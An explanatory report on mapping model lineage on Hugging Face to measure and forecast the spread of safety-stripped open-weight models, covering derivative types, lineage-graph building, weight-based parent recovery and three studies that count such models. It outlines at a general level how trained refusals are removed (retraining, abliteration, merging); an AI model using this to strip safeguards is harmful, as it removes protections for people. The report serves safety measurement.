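# Tracing model lineage on open hubs to measure and forecast the spread of safety-stripped AI models

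## What open model hubs record about derivative models

A model hub is a website where people publish trained AI models for others to download. The largest, Hugging Face, holds more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Nvidia has agreed to buy the site and aims to close the deal in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). Many models on the hub are altered versions of other models there. When uploaders name the model they started from, the hub stores the name. Researchers can use these entries to draw a lineage graph, a directed graph whose nodes are models and whose links run from parent to derivative.

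Some makers of derivatives deliberately weaken or remove a model's trained refusals, so that it answers requests the original would have turned down. Many sources call these models "uncensored", but "safety-stripped" is more exact. The lineage graph raises the questions of how fast safety modifications spread and whether anyone can forecast that spread. Both questions matter more as freely downloadable models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, released in June 2026, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

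### Open weights and the kinds of derivative

A language model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

On the hub, a model's base model is the one it was made from. A model can be a derivative of one model and the base of another. Engineers also use "base model" in a different sense, for a model that has not yet had chat training. An invented family of six models, called Larch, illustrates the main kinds of derivative.

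| Model | What it is | Parent | Who publishes it | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | Base model, trained to refuse harmful requests | None | A company | 0 |
| Larch-Clinic | Fine-tune on medical text | Larch | A hospital research group | 20 |
| Larch-Unbound | Fine-tune, safety-stripped | Larch | A producer | 25 |
| Larch-Unbound-Q4 | Quantized copy | Larch-Unbound | A redistributor | 27 |
| Larch-Mix | Merge | Larch-Clinic and Larch-Unbound | A hobbyist | 60 |
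| Larch-Mix-Q4 | Quantized copy | Larch-Mix | The same redistributor | 61 |

A fine-tune is a derivative made by training a model further on new data. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use uncensored models, distinguish training that adjusts every weight from cheaper methods that train only a small part of the model. The cheaper methods often yield an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the original weights. If the hospital group had published only the added weights, Larch-Clinic would be an adapter, and its users would also need a copy of Larch.

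A merge combines the weights of two or more parent models and, unlike fine-tuning, requires no data preparation. The hobbyist who made Larch-Mix hopes it will have the medical knowledge of one parent and the compliance of the other. Whether it still refuses any requests can't be determined from its name and has to be tested.

Quantization means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Storing the 8 billion weights of a model like Larch at 4 bits each instead of 16 shrinks them from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Quantization reduces accuracy somewhat, but *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of safety-modified models on Hugging Face, concludes that quantized models generally remain good enough for most practical work.

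The table also separates producers, who publish original safety-stripped models, from redistributors, who repackage other people's models, usually as quantized copies. This distinction comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which found that the two groups are mostly different accounts. Some redistributors convert models at users' request. Stripped models make up 80% and 74% of the output of the two largest redistributors, but only 6% of the output of the third largest, which converts models of all kinds in bulk. Redistributors' influence extends well beyond stripped models. In a spring review of open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) credited such intermediaries with steering a meaningful portion of what typical users can run.

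Real families have the same structure on a larger scale. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models and give the example of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its family had 147 members over five generations. The original model had eighteen children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. A family without merges is a tree, in which every model has at most one parent. Larch-Mix has more than one parent, so the six models in the Larch family have six links instead of the five they would have in a tree.

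### Refusal training and its removal

After its initial training on a large amount of text, a language model will continue almost any passage, harmful or harmless. Developers then train it to respond acceptably. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the developer trains the model on those ratings. If the raters prefer a refusal over a recipe for explosives, the model learns to refuse. It may well still hold the dangerous knowledge, because the training mainly changes how the model responds to requests.

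A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter its inputs and outputs and monitor how people use it. A downloaded model has no such safeguards unless the person running it adds them. Its refusals do come with the file, but they depend on the same weights as the rest of its behavior, and anyone who has the file can change those weights.

People remove a model's refusals in a few ways. Some retrain the model on data that teaches it to comply. Others edit the weights directly, without retraining, a method called abliteration; the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains the word as a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Merging a stripped model with another can also produce a more capable derivative that lacks refusals. In jailbreaking, by contrast, a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards, and the provider can patch the weakness. A safety-stripped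 model needs no special wording, and its original developer cannot repair copies that other people hold.

The usual measure of the effect is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In tests for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average and modified ones with 80.0%. Both groups answered some requests and refused others, so the difference is one of degree.

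It is less clear how much ability a model loses in the process. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites earlier work in which removal did not substantially lower performance on general tasks, while the Combating Terrorism Center warns of measurable degradation, particularly when people try abliteration on the largest models. These can both be true because methods and model sizes vary so much. Developers have one sturdier defence: they can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a stripped model can produce less of it. Bengio and colleagues consider that approach promising, but they call technical safeguards for open-weight models immature overall.

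### A short history of safety-stripped models

Safety-stripped models first reached a wide public in 2023. That July, *The New York Times* reported on chatbots without the big technology companies' guardrails, built by independent programmers and volunteer teams, according to a summary by the First Amendment Coalition. Early makers mainly retrained existing models, either on toxic datasets or, as Lin and colleagues describe, on ordinary datasets with refusals and other moralising answers removed. Retraining took data, computing time and some skill.

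In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Abliteration grew out of that finding. It spared makers the cost of training, but according to 10a Labs it still required a working knowledge of language models' internals until late 2025. Automated tools then took over most of the work. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an AI security executive said that a job that once required a senior data scientist could now be done by anybody with internet access and a cheap laptop. NPR reported that the hub listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

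Interest in safety-stripped models now extends beyond hobbyists. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that commissioned one from an established producer, after which the usual redistributors copied it like any other release. In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models.

### What a hub page contains

Each model on Hugging Face is stored in a repository, a folder of files that belongs to one account and has a public page. The most visible part of the page is the model card, a text file where the uploader can describe the model, its intended uses, its limits and its training data. The card begins with a block of structured metadata, and the hub turns most of it into tags that visitors can use to filter models. The tags give the model's language, task, licence, datasets and, most important for lineage, its declared parent.

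According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the uploader fills in the parent field with the identifier of one base model, or a list of them for a merge. The hub then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version, unless the uploader sets the relation by hand. None of these four labels is specific to direct weight editing, so an abliterated model, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals, must go under one of them, presumably fine-tune in most cases. The relation tag alone therefore cannot distinguish an abliterated model from a medical fine-tune like Larch-Clinic.

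The hub itself records each model's creation date, likes and downloads. The dates are reliable for models from 2 March 2022 onward. Laufer and colleagues found that every older model carries that date, because the hub only then began to keep track. This matters little for safety-stripped models, since the first wave came a year later. Downloads are harder to use. The hub publishes only a past-month figure and an all-time total, so *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) had to rely on totals its team recorded daily from September 2024. The hub also counts downloads by repository and publishes no figures per user. Someone who downloads Larch-Unbound-Q4 afresh onto five rented machines may add five downloads, while a company that downloads it once and serves it to thousands of customers may add one.

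Nearly everything on the page about lineage or safety therefore comes from the uploader or from software that filled it in at upload. Uploaders don't have to state anything. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* tells newcomers that cards are not required, and about 67% of models had one when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. Documentation also tends to get shorter and more formulaic from parent to child, which is a problem because the derivatives furthest from the original most need their ancestry explained. The licence field can mislead too, since Laufer and colleagues found that licences drifted toward more permissive terms over the generations, sometimes departing from the parent's terms.

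The number of repositories can also differ from the number of distinct sets of weights. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them through the parent field. If a second redistributor also quantized Larch-Unbound, the family would gain a seventh repository with nothing new in it. Some repositories, on the other hand, hold several versions of a model. A researcher who counts repositories in the Larch family could report four safety-stripped models (Larch-Unbound, Larch-Mix and the two quantized copies), while a researcher who counts acts of removal would report only one. 10a Labs state that their figures refer to repositories unless they say otherwise, and a reader of any count in this field should look for such a statement first.

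### The reach of the public record

Despite these faults, the records are unusually good material for studying how a risky modification spreads. There are a great many of them, and anyone can collect them, so one team can check another's work. They are also dated, so a researcher can put the release of Larch, the first stripped fine-tune and each later copy in order and measure the delays. Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest families and found S-curves, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. New products and ideas often spread this way, which is a reason to try network diffusion models. These are mathematical models of how something spreads through a network, unrelated to the "diffusion models" that generate images. The S-curves are not proof that they fit, since many different processes produce the same shape. Forecasters also have few large families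 to learn from. In the sample behind *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, 52 of 4,121 models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes.

The graph contains only what people publish and leave in place. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and keeps the result, or shares it only privately, adds no node. People also copy models to other sites, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of open-weight models across the web as irreversible. Nodes can also disappear. After 10a Labs collected its data, one large redistributor's profile and models disappeared from the hub, including 936 of the quantized copies in the study. A graph built from the hub's current pages would omit these copies, although people who downloaded them may well still have them.

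Hubs can't record how people use these models, because people run them on their own computers, often without an internet connection. Neither the hub nor the original developer sees what users ask. A download count doesn't show whether someone used a model for fraud, for security research or not at all.

Makers' intentions are equally hard to judge from a model's page. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told NPR that AI models are tools, and objected to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. Others interviewed for the same report pointed to legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that removing a model's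 safeguards does not necessarily mean its maker designed it for those purposes. In early October 2026 the hub took down one derivative whose name advertised offensive cyber use. Others with similar marketing stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

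## Building a lineage graph and recovering missing parent links

Building a lineage graph starts with a bulk download of the hub's own records. Laufer and colleagues' dataset of 1.86 million models was the largest of its kind when it appeared in 2025, and their study is a good guide to building a graph and judging how far to trust it. Where an uploader left out a parent or gave the wrong one, researchers can sometimes recover the link by comparing the models themselves, though so far they have tried this only on very small model families.

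### From crawl to graph

Hugging Face's application programming interface (API) lets programs request lists of up to 1,000 models at a time. Laufer and colleagues paged through these lists until they had a record for every public model. They then made a second pass to fetch the model cards, one request per card. The full dataset took up about 10 gigabytes, and the records without cards took up about half a gigabyte. A team that wants only the graph can skip the second pass, because the first already includes the declared parents.

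Each record is a short block of text that includes the model's tags. The tag for a declared parent consists of a prefix, such as "base_model:finetune:", followed by the parent's identifier. A program reading the record of Larch-Clinic, the medical fine-tune in the invented Larch family, would find that prefix followed by Larch's identifier and draw a link from Larch to Larch-Clinic. The prefix also gives the link's type, which is worth storing with every link because different studies need different links. Laufer and colleagues excluded adapters and quantized copies when they studied how traits pass down a family, because these seldom have offspring. Anyone studying redistributors would want the quantized copies most.

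A merge needs a link from each of its parents, which turns the tree into a directed acyclic graph, a graph in which no path leads back to its starting point. Keeping only one parent per merge preserves the tree, which is much easier to work with. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their trait analysis and followed only the first-listed parent when they measured the shape of whole families. They found merges to be considerably rarer than other derivatives, so this shortcut probably does little harm in a study of the whole hub. It could do a lot of harm in a study of safety-stripped models if the stripped parent is listed second. Laufer and colleagues also expect that growing use of merges could eventually join nearly all models into one connected group, and "family" would no longer be a useful unit to count.

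The next step is to handle duplicates. The hub changes during the crawl, so the same model can appear on two pages of the list, and matching identifiers removes these repeats. Re-uploads are harder to detect because someone has copied a model's files into a new repository, perhaps without declaring the source, and the hub lists the same weights as two models. Identical files have identical checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, so a program can find exact copies without comparing billions of numbers. It is safer to keep the copy as a node and mark it as a duplicate than to delete it, because a study of copying needs it and a count of distinct models can still exclude it.

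Finally, the graph needs a snapshot date. Crawling millions of records takes time, and without a cut-off the first records collected describe an earlier state of the hub than the last. The simplest rule is to drop every model created after the crawl began. Because uploaders can add or change parent tags later, a single snapshot still shows only the tags in place on the day of the crawl, not earlier ones. It also omits models that their owners deleted before the crawl, though their children may still have tags pointing to them. The graph should include a placeholder node for each of these missing parents. If Larch-Unbound, the family's safety-stripped fine-tune, disappeared from the hub, a placeholder would at least show that its quantized copy and the merge shared a parent.

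Creation dates offer a simple check on the finished graph, since a parent should normally be older than its child. If a link breaks this rule, either the tag is wrong or someone uploaded the parent late. The check can't tell parent from child among models made before 2 March 2022, because they are all recorded with that creation date. A growth chart that takes the dates at face value would also show all these models appearing on one day. Laufer and colleagues add that the shared date may make the records of these models look more alike than they are.

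### What the links reveal about the records

A lineage graph makes it possible to compare each child's record with its parent's. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links and found that they differed in 14.98%, or roughly 48,000. The 20 most common licences can be ranked so that 84% of the changes move down the ranking, with Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences at the top and permissive and share-alike licences at the bottom. The Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on a copy of the agreement. But when children of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such a term.

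Laufer and colleagues suspect that uploaders' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Habit might also explain much of it, since many uploaders may choose the same licence every time. Either way, a licence is poor evidence of ancestry. If a child's licence conflicts with its declared parent's, the declared parent may well be correct and the licence wrong.

A child's card is also about half as long as its parent's on average, a drop of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". This wording appears in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges or quantized copies, which suggests that it comes from training software.

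Laufer and colleagues scored the similarity of two records by the terms they share, giving rare terms more weight. Members of one family were much more alike than random pairs. Surprisingly, though, two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would make siblings drift independently and differ more from each other than from their parent, so the children must be changing in the same direction.

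Part of this may come from the tags themselves. Every fine-tune of Larch has a tag naming Larch as its parent, so the siblings share a term that Larch lacks. The pattern also held for the text of the model cards, but a shared template could produce it there. Whatever the cause, a researcher who looks for a missing parent by finding the most similar record will tend to find a sibling, which rules out this way of repairing the graph.

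There is independent evidence that the declared links carry real information. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) predicts how well language models will score on benchmark questions they have not yet answered. Its method gives each model a list of numbers summarising its strengths and penalises large differences between the lists of linked models. Across 2,934 models from the hub, using the links raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points over methods without them, which could not have happened if the links were mostly noise. Because the penalty ignores the direction of a link, the result supports the claim that linked models are related but does not show which is the parent.

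### Why links go missing further down

The parent tag comes from the model card's metadata block, so a model without a card will usually lack a declared parent as well. Laufer and colleagues report that models with family ties almost always have a card, while missing cards are far more common among models with no ties. Because the ties are read from the cards, an undocumented derivative looks the same in the graph as an original, so this pattern doesn't show that most undocumented models are originals. The graph has 191,072 fine-tuning links, so only about one model in ten has a declared fine-tuning parent. It is unknown how many of the others should have one.

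As documentation gets thinner with each generation, uploaders become more likely to omit the parent model. Researchers trying to recover the missing link by hand also have less text to work with, and a card copied from a template may describe little beyond the training run.

Missing links also compound across generations. If uploaders declare 90% of links at every generation, 90% of children connect to the original model, but only 81% of grandchildren do, because both links have to be present, and only 66% of models four links down. The loss is steeper if the declared share falls from one generation to the next. The fine-tuning graph contains 40,922 three-generation chains and 10,965 four-generation chains, and part of that decline could be due to missing tags rather than a lack of interest in building on derivatives.

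One weakness in the argument is that Laufer and colleagues measured card length, which is only a proxy for the rate of missing parents. A parent tag takes one line, so even a two-line card can contain it. Training software that writes the card may also fill in the parent more reliably than a person would, in which case some of the shortest cards could have the best tags.

### One missing tag and one false one

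The Larch family shows how such errors affect a count. Larch is the parent of Larch-Clinic and Larch-Unbound, which are both parents of the merged model, Larch-Mix. Larch-Unbound and Larch-Mix each have a quantized copy.

Suppose the producer of Larch-Unbound declared no parent, and the redistributor who made Larch-Unbound-Q4 listed its parent as Larch instead of Larch-Unbound. The redistributor's mistake is easy to make because Larch is the better-known name.

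| | True graph | Missing tag | Missing and false tags | Both errors, first-listed parent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Models without a parent | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Descendants of Larch | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Descendants of Larch-Clinic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Descendants of Larch-Unbound | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The missing tag cuts Larch's descendants from five to three. Larch-Unbound and its quantized copy drop out, but Larch-Mix and Larch-Mix-Q4 stay because they still connect through Larch-Clinic. The false tag then brings the total back to four by making Larch-Unbound-Q4 look like an ordinary quantized copy of a model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher who checked only the total would think the graph nearly right, but anyone using it to label models would mislabel Larch-Unbound-Q4.

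The last column also applies the shortcut of keeping only the first parent listed for each merge, which here is Larch-Clinic. The stripped model now has no descendants, although it actually has three. If the hobbyist had listed Larch-Unbound first, it would have kept two. The order in which a merge's parents are listed can therefore affect the count of a stripped model's descendants as much as a missing tag does.

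### Other maps of the same hub

Laufer and colleagues describe their work as an answer to the call for a fuller map of the hub in Model Atlas, by Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues. By their account, Model Atlas offered a dataset of 1.1 million models and showed that directed graphs could be drawn for certain families. HuggingGraph, by Mohammad Shahedur Rahman and colleagues, used the hub's API to build a graph of 402,654 nodes. The earlier ecosystem graphs of Rishi Bommasani and colleagues covered 128 models.

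These totals depend on when each team crawled the hub and which models it included, so they do not form a growth curve for the hub. Laufer and colleagues counted every public model, including the many with no declared relatives. A team that kept only connected models would get a far smaller graph from the same crawl. Even the largest of these graphs contains far fewer models than the hub now hosts.

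All of these maps give a model with no users the same weight as one with millions. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, weighted models by downloads instead. Because several team members work at Hugging Face, they had access to its internal logs of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Each user's downloads of a model count at most once a day. They took the 200 most downloaded models from each of the 265 weeks, which came to 2,875 distinct models and 49.6% of all downloads.

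Four trained annotators looked for each model's parent in the model card, the code repository and any accompanying paper rather than relying on tags, because the hub's metadata often lacks this detail. They counted a model as derived only if it reused another model's weights, not just its architecture. An expert then reviewed about 10% of the labels and found every field at least 90% accurate. Comparing these hand-labeled links with the declared tags could show roughly how many tags are missing, at least among popular models.

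According to the study's summary, 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models made by continued pretraining (further training of the original kind on new text), and 4% to quantized copies. About 7% went to models that were two or more rounds of derivation from the original. In an anonymised draft of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the caption of the relevant chart repeats the 21% and 4% figures, but the chart's labels give 14.43% for supervised fine-tuning and 2.33% for quantization. The caption may combine categories that the chart lists separately. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, fine-tuning's share is best treated as a range of about 14% to 21%.

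Download counts also change which derivatives appear to matter. Most of the original Granite 3.1 model's children were quantized copies, yet over the whole period quantized models received only a few per cent of the hub's downloads. Their share rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while the share for merges fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. These figures cover the most popular models of every type, including image generators and older text classifiers, so they are weak evidence about the less popular repositories, where most safety-stripped models probably are.

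For some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of a derivative to the original model at the top of its line. Under the rule in their draft, a program follows the parent links until it reaches a model with no known parent. For a merge it follows the first documented parent, and if a parent is missing or no longer public, the credit stays where it is. With the faulty tags in the example above, the rule would credit downloads of Larch-Unbound to its producer and downloads of Larch-Unbound-Q4 to the company behind Larch. The researchers also acknowledge in the draft that the record leaves out models that owners had removed, renamed or made private before the data collection.

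### Recovering parents from the weights

Every map so far depends on what people wrote down. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that a declared parent can be wrong without dishonesty, through an omission, a mistake or a re-upload by a third party. The weights are a second source of evidence, which an uploader can't get wrong by accident.

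A model's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Fine-tuning moves a model a short way from its parent's point. Two models trained from scratch start at unrelated random points and finish far apart, even if they behave alike. A small distance between two models with the same architecture is therefore strong evidence that they belong to one family.

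Distance can also separate parents from siblings, which the hub's records could not do. Suppose that training moved Larch-Clinic 3 units from Larch and Larch-Unbound 4 units from Larch. With so many dimensions, two unrelated changes are nearly always close to perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the two fine-tunes are about 5 units apart, and each is nearer to its parent than to its sibling. Larch-Unbound-Q4 differs from Larch-Unbound only by rounding, so it lies much closer to Larch-Unbound, say 0.2 units away, than to its declared parent, Larch, which is about 4 units away. These distances would correct both errors in the example by suggesting Larch as the missing parent of Larch-Unbound and showing that the quantized copy's tag is false.

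A program can turn distances between models into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the models with the smallest total distance. Ogawa and colleagues tried this on 25 small families they had built themselves, and it found every true link. Because distance is the same in both directions, the links don't show which model is the parent. If the original model is known, pointing every link away from it gives the direction from parent to child.

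If it isn't known, the direction of a link has to be inferred in another way. MoTHer, a method by Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues, uses the kurtosis of the weights, which measures how many extreme values there are compared with ordinary ones. According to Ogawa and colleagues, MoTHer places links by distance, orients them by kurtosis, and assembles the tree with the Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm. This algorithm first picks the best-scoring parent for each model. Sometimes these picks form a loop, such as A being the parent of B and B the parent of A. The algorithm then treats the loop as a single node, breaks it where doing so lowers the total score least, and repeats until no loops remain. The result is the tree with the best total score, in which some models may not have their best-scoring parent.

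On a real hub, creation dates could replace much of this work. They could also reveal an error that never arises in the clean test families. Larch-Mix is the average of its parents, Larch-Clinic and Larch-Unbound, so it lies halfway between them, 2.5 units from each. It also happens to lie 2.5 units from Larch. These are the three shortest distances among the four models, so the minimum spanning tree uses them. With Larch as the root, the tree would get every parent wrong, making Larch-Mix the child of Larch and the parent of Larch-Clinic and Larch-Unbound. The dates expose the mistake because Larch-Mix appeared on day 60, after its supposed children, which appeared on days 20 and 25.

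The perpendicular rule may fail for safety-stripped models. It holds for unrelated changes, but two people who strip the same parent are trying to make the same change. If both move the parent's weights by the same amount, in directions less than 60 degrees apart, the two stripped models will be closer to each other than to the parent, and a program would present one as the child of the other. This might be common among abliterated models, because their makers apply similar edits to the same weights. The published tests do not cover this case.

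### Testing one pair at a time

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower question, using both weights and behaviour to test whether one given model was fine-tuned from another. The method subtracts the suspected child's weights from the parent's and adds the difference to the weights the parent started from. This produces a third model that should hold roughly the knowledge that fine-tuning altered or erased. All three models then answer the same questions. If the pair is genuine, the child's and the third model's answers together should account for the parent's. A small network, trained on pairs with known relationships, scores how well they do, and a pair that scores above a threshold counts as parent and child.

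For language models, the researchers took two families from Hugging Face. One had five parents derived from Llama 3.1 8B with 22 further fine-tunes, and the other had two parents derived from Qwen2.5 1.5B with 49. Each model answered 300 questions five times. The method recognised 97% of the true pairs in the Llama family and 99% in the Qwen family, and wrongly flagged 2% and 1% of the false pairs. An earlier method that uses only the weights recognised about 80% of the true pairs and wrongly flagged 33% and 21% of the false ones.

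Scores also fell as models became more distantly related. The team trained more than 500 image classifiers of one type, and scores clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 for parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents, and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated pairs mostly scored below 0.2. If language models separate as cleanly, a reader of the graph could use the scores to tell a direct link from one that skips a generation.

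Detection worsened for language models with a large share of their weights removed, although these models had also lost much of their usefulness. It also worsened when a network with a different structure had learned to imitate the original, but such a network is arguably not a derivative, since it inherits no weights.

On a hub, the more serious problem is the number of candidate parents. A false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% is excellent for checking one declared parent, but a researcher with an orphaned model might have 1,000 candidates with the same architecture. At those rates, the test would return 10 to 20 false parents along with the true one. The test also needs the parent's starting weights and labelled pairs for training. For real hub models, those labels presumably come from the same declarations the method is meant to check.

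### Rebuilding whole trees

Ogawa and colleagues aimed to recover entire lineage trees without seeing the models' weights. Their method needs only the probability that a model gives to each word of a supplied text, so it suits models available only through a paid service. Fine-tuning a model raises that probability for the training examples, and models later fine-tuned from that model inherit the increase.

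For any two models *f* and *m*, the researchers measure how much better *m* fits the examples of each training task than *f* does, as an average difference in log-probability. If *f* is the parent of *m*, exactly one task should show a large gain, the one that turned *f* into *m*. If *f* is a grandparent, two tasks should show gains. If *f* is really a descendant of *m*, at least one task should show a loss, because *f* learned something that *m* never did. A sibling should show both a gain and a loss. The score for "*f* is the parent of *m*" is

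largest gain − the greater of (second-largest gain, size of the largest loss).

Suppose a model's gains and losses relative to its parent on three tasks are +0.9, 0 and 0. The score is 0.9, as high as it could be. A grandparent with +0.9, +0.6 and 0 scores 0.3, a sibling with +0.9, 0 and −0.5 scores 0.4, and a descendant with 0, 0 and −0.7 scores −0.7. Unlike a distance, the score changes when the two models are swapped, so it can show which one is the parent. The method, TRACE-Edge, feeds the scores for all pairs into the Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm. A variant, TRACE-Set, estimates which tasks each model and its ancestors trained on, and looks for a parent whose set is smaller by exactly one task.

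The test families came from three original models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tests used five designs with five trees each. Four designs had seven models per tree and one had nine. The table gives the average share of models for which each method found the right parent.

| Method | Probing with the training examples | Probing with similar, unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attach every model to the root | 0.317 | 0.317 |
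| Tree built from differences in output | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |

With the original training examples, TRACE-Set identifies about five in six parents correctly. Outsiders seldom have those examples, and with similar ones the best method identifies little more than half. The signal inherited from a model's ancestors is the one that weakens. The sign of the change correctly identified 92% of the tasks those ancestors had trained on when the training examples were used, but only 46% with unseen examples. In the trees grown from Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE-Edge with unseen examples found only 23% of the parents, which is worse than attaching every model to the root.

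The test conditions were also easier than those on any hub. In the main results, the root is known, the investigator has a complete list of the training tasks, and no model in the tree is missing. Every model in a tree was trained with the same settings, and there were no merges. Abliteration and quantization would also be hard for the method to handle, because neither has to involve training on new examples, so there may be no task that the model should fit better afterward.

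The number of comparisons is also a problem. The 25 trees contain 160 parents to find, each from six or eight candidates. Laufer and colleagues' snapshot contains 1.86 million models, which makes about 3.5 trillion ordered pairs, too many to score. There is also little reason to work from probabilities on an open hub, since the weights can be downloaded and simple distance recovered every link in the same trees.

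A sensible repair would therefore start by considering only older models with the same architecture, since no others can be parents of an orphaned fine-tune. Comparing a small sample of the weights should be enough to discard most of these, so full distances are needed only for the few that remain. A team could measure its accuracy by hiding some declared links that it has good reason to trust and counting how many the procedure restores. The restored links should have their own type in the graph so that later users can leave them out.

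This method can't restore a parent that is no longer on the hub. If Larch-Unbound disappeared, the nearest older model to Larch-Unbound-Q4 would be Larch, and a program would link the two. But the distance between them would be 4 units, and rounding accounts for only 0.2, so something other than quantization must have happened in between. The graph should record an unknown parent there instead of a direct link.

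## Identifying models whose safeguards have been removed

A lineage graph doesn't show which models have had their refusals removed, and the hub has too many models to test them all. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing one model takes at least ten minutes, so installing all 3 million in turn would take about 57 years. Three teams have instead worked mainly from what uploaders write, producing lists of 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360 entries. The teams searched in different places and counted different things. Growth of the hub can't explain all of the differences between their totals, because the list of 11,598 is two months older than the list of 8,608.

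### Three searches of the hub

The simplest method is a keyword search. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj wrote a script that searched models' names, tags and cards for 18 words and word stems, including "uncensored" and "unfilter". The script recorded which terms found each model and merged the results. Further rules then removed models of the wrong type, such as image generators, speech systems and text classifiers, but kept models whose type was unclear. On 9 September 2025, this left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts.

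Those rules filter only by type of model, so a keyword match alone marks a model as stripped. A chat-style model built to flag unsafe text could be wrongly included, because "unsafe" is one of the terms. The invented Larch-Unbound, which is stripped, would be missed if its tags and card used none of the 18 terms. Sokhansanj acknowledges that the search may have missed models with other names. The 20 modified models Sokhansanj later tested can't be used to estimate how often a match was wrong, because they were selected from models that already looked modified, with preference given to large and recent ones.

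10a Labs ran a wider search, using 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and including everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidates. 10a Labs then used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to classify each one as an original stripped model, compressed copy, merge, malicious dataset or false hit. Of the candidates, 5,367 (30.3%) were classified as false hits. The remaining 12,360 include 178 datasets, which leaves 12,182 models.

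The rejected candidates suggest how much a keyword list alone can overcount. If three in ten of Sokhansanj's matches were also wrong, only about 6,000 would remain, though the two teams used different search terms. 10a Labs ran the GPT-5 classifier once and no human checked its answers, so its error rate is unknown. The team did not measure precision (the share of flagged models that belong on the list) or recall (the share of all stripped models that the list contains).

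Lin and colleagues collected candidate models from four sources. They found 15,732 by searching for 15 terms associated with uncensored models, and 1,566 by searching for the names of 41 mainstream models. A directory of language models supplied 352, and a set of web applications supplied 160. After removing duplicates, they had 17,104 models, which they passed to UFinder, a neural network that infers a model's label partly from its parents and training data.

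| | Keyword search | Language-model classifier | UFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
| Data up to | September 2025 | March 2026 | July 2025 |
| What counts | A matching term | Intentional removal of trained refusals | Lack of proper safeguards, for any reason |
| Candidates | All matches for 18 terms | 17,727 | 17,104 |
| Kept | 8,608 repositories | 12,360 repositories | 11,598 models |
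| Check on the labels | None on a random sample | None | Cross-validation and tests of 106 models |

### How UFinder infers a label

Many model cards don't indicate whether the model still refuses harmful requests. In these cases, UFinder relies on the training datasets and parent models that the card lists. If a dataset is toxic or a parent model's safeguards were removed, the model has probably had its safeguards removed too, even if its maker never says so.

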